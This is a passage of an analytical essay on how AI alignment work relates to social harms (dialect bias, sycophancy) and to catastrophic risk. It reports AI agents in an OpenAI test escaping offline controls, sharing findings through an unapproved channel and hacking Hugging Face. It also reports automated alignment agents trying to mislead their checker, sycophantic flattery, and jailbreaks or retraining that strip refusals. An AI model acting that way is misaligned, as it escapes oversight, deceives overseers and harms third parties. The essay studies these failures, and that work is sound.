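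Human feedback did not clearly change the hidden stereotypes. On the same scale from −2 to 2, the adjectives that GPT-3 linked to the dialect averaged −1.15 and those of GPT-3.5 averaged −1.03, a difference that chance could easily produce. Hofmann and colleagues correctly write that human feedback widens the gap between open and hidden stereotypes, but the gap grew only because the open ones improved while the hidden ones stayed about the same. They also write that models trained with human feedback have stronger hidden prejudice, which this comparison doesn't establish. The comparison covers only one pair of models, which may differ in ways other than human feedback.

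The prejudice affected decisions. Given only one text from a defendant accused of an unspecified crime, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in Standard American English. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for Standard American English. Nobody should decide a trial this way, but an employer might well give the hiring agent an applicant's social media posts. When the models matched writers to jobs, the occupations they associated least with African American English mostly required a university degree.

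Hofmann and colleagues attribute the pattern to what developers look for. Open racism is easy to recognise, so data filters and raters remove much of it. The commonly used sets of rated answers contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects alike, so the reward model is not trained to penalise dialect prejudice.

### Do current models still have it?

All of those models are old, but newer ones show the same bias. For *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, between January and March 2026. He gave them short texts with the same content in both dialects and asked yes-or-no questions about each. All 19 were less likely to call the writer hireable when the text was in African American English. The gap averaged 30.5 percentage points and was statistically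 significant for 14 of the models. The gap for whether a text sounded professional was 77.4 points, though that could be defended as a judgement about formality more easily than the gap in hireability could.

Törnberg got the opposite result when the only clue was a name. All 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with White names, by 3.1 points on average, and people with Arab names as more hireable by 7.6. Yet 18 of the 19 rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained against the form of bias that auditors test most often, and have overcorrected. He didn't test the models before that training, so this is only a plausible guess. Whatever the cause, an auditor who only swapped the names on CVs would conclude that the hiring agent slightly favoured Black applicants, and would miss the penalty for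 writing in their dialect.

The hireability gap comes from just 15 pairs of short introductions that Törnberg constructed, so it is better evidence of the direction of the bias than of its size. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found bias in the same direction with real tweets. They asked three models from Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI to rate tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness, using the same 2,019 pairs as Hofmann and colleagues. When the models rated each tweet separately, most of the gaps were small or moderate. When they rated both versions together, the gaps generally grew, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek's model, though they didn't grow consistently in some other versions of Meta's model. The hiring agent compares applicants to make a shortlist, so a test that scores them one at a time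 could understate its bias.

When Kondapally and colleagues also told the models which dialect each tweet was in, the DeepSeek and OpenAI models became more biased in side-by-side comparisons. They present this result as contrary to that of Hofmann and colleagues, who had found open stereotypes to be positive. But Hofmann and colleagues named a racial group, not a dialect. A model may have learned not to disparage African Americans and still treat the name of their dialect as a sign of poor writing.

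*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) reports a less striking result. It measured how likely ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, were to describe a tenant, neighbour or roommate with words such as "unreliable". African American English made negative words about 17% more likely on average. This effect was small relative to the variation in the data, and only modestly larger than the shift the same method produced when a person liked red instead of blue. Some pairs of opposites also became more likely together, such as "dirty" and "clean" for roommates who spoke African American English. Part of the effect may therefore come from the models' unfamiliarity with the dialect rather than from a consistent stereotype.

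Abdullah and Orji's comparison of two Nigerian varieties is more informative. Nigerian Pidgin attracted more negative words than Standard American English, and the word "foreign" became more than twice as likely as a description of a neighbour. Standard Nigerian English attracted fewer negative words than Standard American English. Hostility to Nigerians alone can't explain the difference between the two Nigerian varieties, so the prestige of a way of speaking seems to matter too. However, a language model produced the Nigerian sentences, so they may not represent how Nigerians write, although two native speakers checked them.

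Safety-trained models can also respond differently to what people say about themselves and to how they write. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) collected more than 24,000 answers from two open-weight models on gender, race, religion and politics. A user who wrote "I'm Black" got more refusals, while a request phrased in African American English got almost none. The answers to the dialect request were also less sanitised, especially on politics and religion. Haq and Saldías think the safeguards react to explicit words for a group. But they used one fixed phrase for each dialect, and the African American English phrase began with "Yo", so the models may have been responding to an informal tone.

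A more direct remedy is to train the model to treat the two dialects alike. Kondapally and colleagues did this with Meta's model, using its scores for the standard version of each tweet as the target for both versions. When the model rated tweets separately, the gap narrowed for half of the 12 traits, although the paper gives conflicting lists of which ones. When it compared tweets side by side, the gap narrowed for four traits and widened for eight. Instructing the models to be fair sometimes worked better, but the results depended heavily on the wording. Neither method is yet a dependable fix for a system that ranks people.

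### Bias in the reward model

The studies so far test finished models, so it is hard to tell at which stage the bias entered. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, examined preference training itself by testing 17 reward models. They used a program to translate 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, into African American English, along with the answers. The reward models picked the better answer less often after translation, by 4 percentage points on average. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models.

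In one case, the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. In standard English, the reward model scored the refusal higher, but in African American English it gave the higher score to the answer that supplied a number. A developer who trained a chatbot with this reward model would be teaching it to protect privacy less well for some users than for others.

Mire and colleagues also report that reward models score standard English higher than African American English, but their evidence is mixed. All 17 models gave higher average scores to the original answers than to machine translations of them into African American English. On pairs written by people, 11 of the 17 gave higher average scores to African American English, although two of those differences weren't significant. Awkward machine translation may explain some of the gap in the first test. The second test isn't conclusive either, because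 the texts had no prompt, which is an unusual way to use a reward model.

### Sycophancy

Preference training mostly fails to remove dialect bias, and it can create another social harm, sycophancy, which is also a standard problem in alignment research. When raters reward agreement, the model learns to agree. Suppose a recruiter rejects a candidate who arrived five minutes late because of a delayed train, then asks an AI hiring agent whether that was fair. A sycophantic agent might say it was. This is an alignment failure because the developer wanted the agent to give helpful advice, not flattery. It is also a social harm because it hurts the candidate, who took no part in the conversation.

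On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model flattered people too much. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but its scores looked good, users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy.

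The problem extended beyond one update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The Decoder describes one example, in which someone asked whether it was all right to leave rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

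In the 2025 preprint of the same study, Cheng and colleagues collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the community had decided that they had. The models cleared the writer in 51% of cases. This shows that the models often defend behaviour that a crowd has condemned. It doesn't measure how much more lenient they are than ordinary people, because the way the posts were chosen makes the human figure zero.

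Flattery also changed what people intended to do. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot set up either to endorse their actions or not to. On a seven-point scale, those with the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than those with the other version, and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. In an experiment with 804 people and imaginary conflicts, the effects were larger, at 2.04 and 1.45 points.

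People nevertheless rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers about 9% higher in quality in both experiments. They also trusted that chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trains on such ratings will reward the behaviour that made people less willing to apologise.

The title's claim about dependence goes further than these two experiments show. They measured willingness to return after one session, and a person can plan to use a chatbot again without depending on it. They also measured intentions to apologise rather than actual apologies. The comparison group talked to a less agreeable chatbot, so some of the difference between the groups may come from that chatbot's criticism rather than the other's flattery. The published version adds a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants, and reports the same effect after a single interaction.

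Better ratings could help, for example if developers asked people to rate advice a week later, or had someone rate it on behalf of the other person in the quarrel. Developers could also test for sycophancy before each release, as OpenAI failed to do. But few researchers outside the companies can see how people behave after months of use. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) sorted 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities. Over time, the companies focused more on alignment and testing before release, and less on bias. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes uses and effects such as persuasion, misinformation or medical advice. A language model sorted the papers, mostly from titles and abstracts, and companies also do research they never publish. Still, the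 companies have the best data on flattery's effects and appear to publish little about them.

### One cause, two kinds of harm

Sycophancy shows up in both fields' tests because the training rewards something close to pleasing people. Training can also cause harm that has no obvious connection to its content. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) took GPT-4o after its usual training and trained it further on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not mentioning them. The examples had nothing to do with ethics or social groups.

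Betley and colleagues then asked the fine-tuned model eight questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, including recommendations that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. When asked what it thought about men and women, the fine-tuned model sometimes gave crudely sexist answers. An alignment researcher and a social-harm evaluator could each have found a problem with this model and traced it to the same 6,000 training examples.

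The eight questions were a selected set. On a larger set that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. In a version published in *Nature* in January 2026, they report misaligned answers in up to half of cases for some models.

The flawed code alone wasn't enough to cause the effect, since the model didn't become broadly misaligned when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The misaligned model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give people dangerous code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found support for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They identified a pattern of internal activity associated with a "toxic persona", and could make the model behave worse or better by strengthening or weakening it. Further training on a few hundred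 harmless examples largely reversed the misalignment.

This is good evidence that some social harms and some alignment failures share a cause, and that one fix can address both, but this may not be typical. The experiments trained models on bad examples rather than on people's ratings, and prejudice against a dialect probably has a simpler cause in the models' training text. A developer could remove the toxic persona completely and still have a hiring agent that marks down applicants who use African American English.

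### Whose preferences count

Raters have so far overlooked some harms and rewarded others. When they disagree, someone has to decide whose judgement the model should follow.

Suppose an applicant asks the hiring agent how to prepare for an interview. Answer A tells her to drop her dialect if she wants to sound professional. Answer B suggests practising responses to likely questions. The developer asks 100 people, ten of whom speak the dialect, to score both answers out of 10.

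| Raters | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 90 who don't speak the dialect | 8 | 7 |
| 10 who speak it | 3 | 7 |
| Average of all 100 | 7.5 | 7.0 |

Answer A has the higher average score, although it is slightly better for most people and much worse for the rest. Preference training usually loses even more information than averaging does, because it records only which answer each rater chose. In this example, 90 of the 100 raters would choose A. If 20 of them spoke the dialect, the two answers would have equal average scores, but A would still win by 80 votes to 20.

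One response is to recruit raters who better represent the people a model affects. Mire and colleagues note that developers publish little about who their raters are, and that these raters often don't represent users. Better recruitment would help when raters misjudge something out of ignorance, as the crowdworkers did when they mistook a dialect for abuse. It wouldn't help the ten people in the table, because they are already included and still lose.

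Some methods keep each group's preferences separate. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) learn a reward model for each group, then train the language model to do as well as possible for whichever group is worst off. In the table, that rule picks answer B, because its lowest score is 7 and A's is 3. They report that the method improved results for minority groups by more than 33% over ordinary preference training, without making them worse for the majority. However, the groups were artificial and differed in tastes such as liking short answers, while real groups overlap and have more fundamental disagreements.

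One drawback is that the rule would favour the wishes of a group that objects to women managing men if that group were the worst off under every fair answer. Someone has to decide which groups count and which complaints deserve weight, because a formula can't.

Another approach is to ask the public for principles instead of ratings. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the resulting rules. The model showed less bias across nine social categories than one trained on Anthropic's own rules, and did about as well on language, mathematics and helpfulness. The organisers favoured rules with support across different groups of voters, which leaves the hardest disagreements unresolved. The participants were also all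 American, so they don't represent users elsewhere.

Even within one group, people may want different things. Mire and colleagues found that reward models favour replies in standard English even when the user writes in African American English. Some speakers might want a chatbot to answer in their dialect, while others might take that as mockery. Mire and colleagues argue that researchers need to work with speakers of the dialect to find out what they want.

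All of these methods still start from the people a developer chooses to ask. The hiring agent's ratings would normally come from recruiters and hired raters, while a rejected applicant sees at most a short message. She could rate the message's tone, but not the ranking behind it. To find out whether the ranking was fair, someone would have to compare her outcome with those of other applicants.

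## Does an aligned model lower the risk of catastrophe?

Alignment research has had mixed success against social harm, and its effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on how the catastrophe would happen. Suppose the hiring agent helps cause a blackout in several cities. It might have broken into the grid by itself because doing so helped it finish a task, or a customer might have told it to. The blackout might also have happened without anyone intending harm, if several vendors, each afraid of losing sales, gave their agents wide access to customers' computers before testing them properly, and a fault spread from one system to the next.

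An agent that reliably did what its maker and customers intended would not attack a power grid unprompted, so alignment research directly addresses the danger of a system acting on its own. It does not protect against a customer who wants such an attack, does little about vendors who skip tests to keep up with one another, and may even make both dangers worse.

### A system acting on its own

The case for fearing a misaligned system rests largely on instrumental convergence, the idea that power and resources help with almost any goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer two objections to it. The first is that a system has no reason to seek enormous power when a moderate amount would do, especially as seizing power has drawbacks. They reply that the drawbacks would be small for a system far abler than people, and that some goals, such as "maximise pleasure", have no natural stopping point,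 unlike "have fun tonight". The second is that an AI may have no overall goal, only habits that worked in training. They reply that seeking power may be one of those habits, and that any system worth calling AGI could plan.

They consider the argument credible but not proven, and they concede that systems with limited goals may be less drawn to power. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is relevant to that concession. OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests to learn what several models could do and which safeguards they would need. Each agent had to find a flaw in a piece of software and use it to retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that got stuck escaped the controls meant to keep them offline, shared discoveries through an unapproved channel, and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers. The agents obtained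 some private data, though no person had told them to attack another company.

The agents gained nothing by it. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Most agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but some had read that the test also checked how they found it. Those agents kept trying to satisfy that check, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't include.

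Trying to retrieve one answer, a very limited goal, led to a large intrusion. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might help the group later, much as instrumental convergence would predict. A limited goal therefore offers little protection if a system keeps trying when it can't achieve that goal.

The incident is much weaker evidence that a system would try to take over. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). Some agents refused to join in. Another had doubts about running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but ran it after a fellow agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

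The break-in was also a failure of containment. OpenAI had not applied the safeguards it uses on its public products, and it later found that the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could make such break-ins over 100 times less likely. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but this is probably optimistic because OpenAI improved that monitoring after studying the incident. One internal team had noticed some of the behaviour in late May, but the people who responded to a security problem in early July didn't understand its significance.

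The outside review covered only part of this history. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine events between 7 and 13 July. According to OpenAI, the agents began leaving messages for one another in May and were still breaking into its internal systems on 19 July.

The tests were part of catastrophic-risk management. OpenAI ran a model with weaker safeguards to find out how dangerous it was, so safety during testing depended more on the model's alignment. Alignment research can therefore lower catastrophic risk before a model's release by making it safer to test. But testers may not know how well aligned the model is. After security incidents involving its own models, Anthropic found that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added a hacking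 exercise with no permitted solution to see whether a model will stop.

### The danger of an obedient system

OpenAI is now training its models to stay within their assigned task and ignore unauthorised instructions. That should make another incident of this kind less likely, but it could also make a model more useful to a criminal who tells it to break into Hugging Face.

Alignment techniques make AI systems more predictable and useful, but they can also make serious misuse possible, a tradeoff that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe. A person who wants to use an AI to carry out a long, complicated plan needs it to follow instructions reliably. A badly misaligned system might misunderstand the plan or pursue something else halfway through. InstructGPT was a small early example of alignment making misuse easier. When users asked for toxic text, its output was more toxic than GPT-3's.

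Alignment techniques also work for developers with harmful aims. A developer could use preference training to reward cruelty, or could alter a model's activations to make it less honest. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite, introduced a method in which a model supplies the feedback that people would otherwise give. The paper acknowledges that the method could make it easier to train "pernicious systems".

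How much an AI system helps with misuse may depend on whether it adapts when people's goals change. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call alignment static if the system's goals match someone's goals now, and dynamic if they would keep matching as that person's goals change. A statically aligned system may become misaligned as circumstances change. Dynamic alignment avoids this problem, but it also means the system would help its owner if the owner decided to seize power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave open which kind of alignment current training produces.

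An example with invented numbers shows how alignment work could raise the total risk. Let $p$ be the chance that a powerful system is misaligned, $d$ the chance of disaster if it is, and $m$ the chance of disaster through misuse if it isn't. The total risk is:

$$pd + (1-p)m$$

Suppose a new technique halves the chance of misalignment but makes the system so obedient that the risk of misuse triples:

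| Invented figures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of misalignment, $p$ | 10% | 5% |
| Chance of disaster if misaligned, $d$ | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of disaster by misuse otherwise, $m$ | 1% | 3% |
| Total risk | 2% + 0.9% = 2.9% | 1% + 2.85% = 3.85% |

With these numbers, the technique works as its inventors hoped but the world becomes more dangerous. The total risk would fall if the risk of misuse rose but stayed below 2%. It would also fall with misuse at 3% if a misaligned system caused disaster more than 39% of the time. People who think misalignment almost always leads to disaster can therefore accept that the tradeoff exists and still want as much alignment research as possible.

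The formula also assumes that nobody can misuse a misaligned system, which is too simple. Alignment comes in degrees, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that partial alignment could combine the dangers of misuse and misalignment. A system might be obedient enough to help with one devastating attack and later act against everyone's wishes.

They don't conclude that researchers should give up on alignment, and they say it may be worth having even if it always increases misuse. They examined only a few techniques and describe the argument as speculative. No one knows the real values of $p$, $d$ and $m$, so it is better to check the tradeoff for each technique than to treat it as an objection to the whole field.

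### Whom should the system obey?

One reply is to align a system with something broader than its user's wishes, such as the law or values that most people share. An agent that obeyed the law would refuse to attack a power grid, whoever asked. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that a broad enough target could remove the tradeoff in principle, because a system that served the goals of everyone whose interests count morally could not be used against any of them.

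A model trained towards a broad goal may not keep it, because someone with a copy of the model can use the same techniques to retrain it towards a narrower one. Laws also differ between countries, and a government can change them to permit what it wants to do, so a model trained to obey the law would stop a criminal more reliably than a dictator.

Developers can also train a model to refuse dangerous requests. They usually want it to be helpful, honest and harmless, but these aims conflict when a user asks for something harmful. Attackers exploit this conflict with jailbreaks, and a small amount of further training can stop the model from refusing. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore regard harmlessness training as an unreliable safeguard against misuse. They add that a model not trained to be helpful would be much less dangerous, even if it never learned to refuse.

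That last comparison matters less for a company deciding what to do next, because developers will make models helpful as long as customers pay for it. A helpful model that refuses most dangerous requests is safer than one that never refuses, but it may still be more dangerous than a model that can barely follow instructions. Much of the disagreement over whether alignment training increases misuse comes from people using different comparisons.

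Restricting access also helps, but how much depends on the access an attack requires. Anyone who can talk to a model can try to jailbreak it. Retraining it requires a copy of the model or a service that lets customers adjust it, and altering its activations requires access to its internals. A company can therefore keep most people from using these more powerful methods by keeping the model on its own computers. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers set during training), all of these methods become available to everyone.

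But restrictions on users don't restrain the people who control the model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider misuse by designers, including those coerced by a government, the most straightforward case of misuse. Restricting powerful models to a few people protects the public from criminals but concentrates power. Publishing the weights spreads that power and lets independent researchers study safety, but also makes misuse easier.

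Some measures are better at avoiding this tradeoff. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend research on robustness, so that unusual inputs can't redirect a model, and on AI control, which limits what a system can do even if it is misaligned. The Hugging Face incident shows why control is useful. Better isolation and monitoring would have obstructed both agents cheating on a test and agents carrying out an attack for an OpenAI employee, as long as the employee couldn't disable those safeguards.

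Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also favour independent risk assessments before release, clear liability for harm, and checks on who is using powerful systems. They expect these rules, and a slower race between developers, to reduce both misuse and misalignment. A race pushes every company to take risks that none would take alone, and better alignment techniques don't remove that pressure. A disaster could therefore follow even if no user were malicious and every developer meant well.

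### Safer, or only more capable?

Alignment work may intensify the race to build stronger models. David Krueger says that alignment techniques turned GPT-3 into a product. If alignment makes models easier to sell, it brings in money that companies can spend on building stronger ones. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that companies have a financial reason to align models with paying users, even where this weakens protection against misuse. They don't measure how alignment work affects the race, which would be hard because it requires knowing how fast AI would have developed without alignment techniques.

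Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, studied the narrower, measurable question of whether models score better on safety tests simply because they are more capable. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics and put each test on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This one combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, so they used it to measure each model's general capability.

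They then ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means that the rankings are identical, 0 means that one tells you nothing about the other, and −1 means that they are exactly reversed. Ren and colleagues scored every test so that higher meant safer. Some of their results were:

| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
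|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, in research on supervising advanced AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against another model | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
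| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not filling gaps in the facts with prejudice | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |

For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so the tests of human preference were much like any other capability test. A company could improve its scores on them by training a bigger model and then advertise this as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". More capable models knew more about ethics, but they were also more sycophantic and did worse in games that tested their behavior.

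Scores on tests of social bias were mostly independent of capability, so they gave information that a general measure of progress would not have provided. An exception was a version of BBQ in which the text supplies the answer. Its scores had a correlation of 0.77 with capability because it mainly tests reading. Its creators had intended it only as a comparison, but Ren and colleagues say that Google DeepMind presented it as a measure of safety.

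Alignment and capability could both improve with model size, so these correlations don't establish that alignment training makes models more capable. A test that correlates with capability can still be useful. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score, which measures how close a model's stated probabilities come to the truth, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy across language models, but it can show which of two training methods gives one particular model better-judged confidence. QuALITY supplies material for experiments on supervision, so stronger models' better answers to its questions are weak evidence about whether the supervision works.

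The models in the study are also old now, and later work doesn't give one clear answer. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten leading models in ten languages. Where the models had more general knowledge, attacks on their safeguards tended to succeed less often, with a correlation of −0.47. But some models and languages were safer on average than others, and removing those averages weakened the correlation to −0.03. This suggests that general ability in a language doesn't by itself explain how safe a model is in that language, although the benchmark couldn't separate the effects of language from those of country.

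*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared 18 models on safety tests for agents and found little agreement between the tests (median correlation 0.22). Among seven of the models, those better at recognising harmless behaviour seemed worse at refusing harmful tasks (−0.64), but across all 18 the relationship vanished (0.02). Ren and colleagues' figures may be similarly unreliable, since they come from only 26 models. The 18-model study was too small to show whether a common factor lay behind the scores, but it suggests that a company could look good by choosing its safety test after seeing the results.

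### Ten failures repaired

If researchers could improve alignment without making models more capable, the worry about safetywashing would matter less. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried to have AI do this work. They gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents one alignment failure at a time to repair in a small open-weight model. The ten failures included dangers more often linked to catastrophe, such as deception, power-seeking, reward hacking and compliance with jailbreaks, as well as social harms such as bias, privacy violations and sycophancy.

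Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and used it to train the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then tested the result on three to five public tests of that failure. For each test, it calculated how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one the method had closed. The final score was the geometric mean of these shares. With two tests, closing 80% of the gap on one and 20% on the other gives $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2}$, or 40%. A method that closed none of the gap on one test scored zero overall, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving the model's result on a single test. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

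The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had not seen. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced nearly all the failures in simulated conversations where another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour. This is good evidence that alignment training can produce specific improvements that don't come from greater general capability.

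The comparison with people is less impressive than it looks. Chen and colleagues asked 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea for each one. But the people had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. For deception, a chart from Anthropic shows 85% for the agents and 20% for the humans, but the 20% is the average of the human proposals, while the 85% is the average of the agents' best results over several runs. In the text, Anthropic says that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

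In a trial closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had found a set of about 2,400 training examples that brought the model's score on an alignment audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The agent was trying to improve the model's score on that audit, whereas the main experiments used the audit as an independent check. The audit also covered only the ten failures. The result doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace the rest of Anthropic's alignment training.

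None of this measures the chance of a catastrophe. The agents need a test that measures improvement, and Chen and colleagues point out that there may be no such test for new or very rare failures. They also didn't check whether the repairs last through long training on other tasks. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised communication increased during that kind of training, before its model attacked Hugging Face. The agents could try many methods because each took half an hour, while the behaviour in July developed over days. A repair that works in short conversations may fail when behaviour develops over days.

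The automated researchers also need supervision. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that checked its proposals. None of the methods they reported came from cheating, though they acknowledge that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post from researchers at Arcadia Impact, describes a more ordinary problem. Each run produces a couple of hundred batches of proposed code changes, full of jargon, and researchers who look through them often get the wrong impression.

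Even a completely reliable automated researcher would not solve the problem of misuse. It could make models better at resisting jailbreaks, but someone with a copy of a model could train that resistance away. Chen and colleagues have published their code so that others can align their own models. Someone could probably use the same search to make a model harmful, by giving high scores for deceiving people or helping with an attack.

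## Can ordinary social harms add up to a catastrophe?

Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that problems usually called ethical or social, such as surveillance, misinformation and job losses, could combine to cause an existential catastrophe, even without an event like a model attacking a power grid. By an existential catastrophe she means human extinction or a decline so severe that humanity could never recover its potential to thrive. If she is right, social-harm evaluators are already studying the early stages of what catastrophic-risk managers want to prevent.

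### Decisive and accumulative risk

Most writing on existential risk from AI assumes what Kasirzadeh calls decisive risk, the possibility of an abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently cripples civilisation. The usual example is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence that takes over the world's resources to make paperclips. Accumulative risk instead comes from smaller harms that weaken society before a shock. Kasirzadeh compares it to climate change, in which no single emission does much damage.

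The two arguments rest on different assumptions at each step:

| Step | Decisive risk | Accumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One misaligned superintelligence | Many AI systems, each doing limited harm |
| Spread | It quickly reaches every important system, because they are all connected | Harm spreads through particular groups of systems, such as finance or the media |
| Growth | Each gain in resources helps it to gain more | Harms from different groups of systems make one another worse |
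| Correction | Nothing can hold it back | Society gets worse at repairing damage as the damage builds up |
| End | The superintelligence's own actions | A shock that a healthier society would have survived |

The accumulative argument doesn't require superintelligence, so its first step is much easier to accept. The steps about growth and correction are more doubtful. A wave of fake videos might make people distrust real news, but it might also make them check their sources.

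Kasirzadeh illustrates the argument with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash, people who no longer trust what they read start to riot, governments can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

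The numbers are part of the story, not forecasts. The story doesn't illustrate her argument very well. She says a fragile enough society could collapse after a "modest" shock, but simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too. The story would be more convincing if the society survived a shock in 2025 but not an identical one in 2040.

### An invented example of erosion

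Here is such a case, with invented numbers. Suppose a society's capacity to absorb shocks starts at 100. Each year, harms from AI reduce it by 5% and repairs restore 3%, for a net loss of 2%. After $t$ years, the capacity is:

$$100 \times 0.98^t$$

After 20 years the society's capacity is about 67. If surviving a shock takes a capacity of 70, the society could survive it at the start but not at the end. It loses that ability in the eighteenth year, although nothing special happens in that year.

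The result depends heavily on the rate of loss:

| Net loss per year | Capacity after 20 years | Can it survive the shock then? |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82 | Yes |
| 1.7% | 71.0 | Yes |
| 1.8% | 69.5 | No |
| 2% | 67 | No |
| 2% at first, rising by 0.2 percentage points each year | 45 | No, and not since the twelfth year |

The last row is closest to Kasirzadeh's argument, because she expects damage to make further damage more likely. With a steady 2% loss, the damage slows down instead, from 2 points of capacity in the first year to about 1.4 in the twentieth.

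A loss of 1.7% would be very hard to tell from one of 1.8%, yet in this example the difference decides whether the society survives. Researchers would first have to define capacity. Backup power, spare hospital beds and trust in election results all help a society survive a shock, but plenty of one may not make up for a lack of another. Researchers would then need to measure how fast capacity is falling, how much of the fall AI causes, how quickly institutions repair damage, and how often shocks of each size occur. Kasirzadeh recommends simulations and monitoring for early warning signs, but leaves the critical thresholds for later work.

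*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) takes a small step towards a model. It defines gradual loss of control much as Kasirzadeh defines accumulative risk, but its flowchart has no final shock. In the flowchart, AI becomes capable, companies adopt it widely, and people lose their jobs and eventually can't afford to live. Because the two theories differ, evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the other.

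### Losing influence without a collapse

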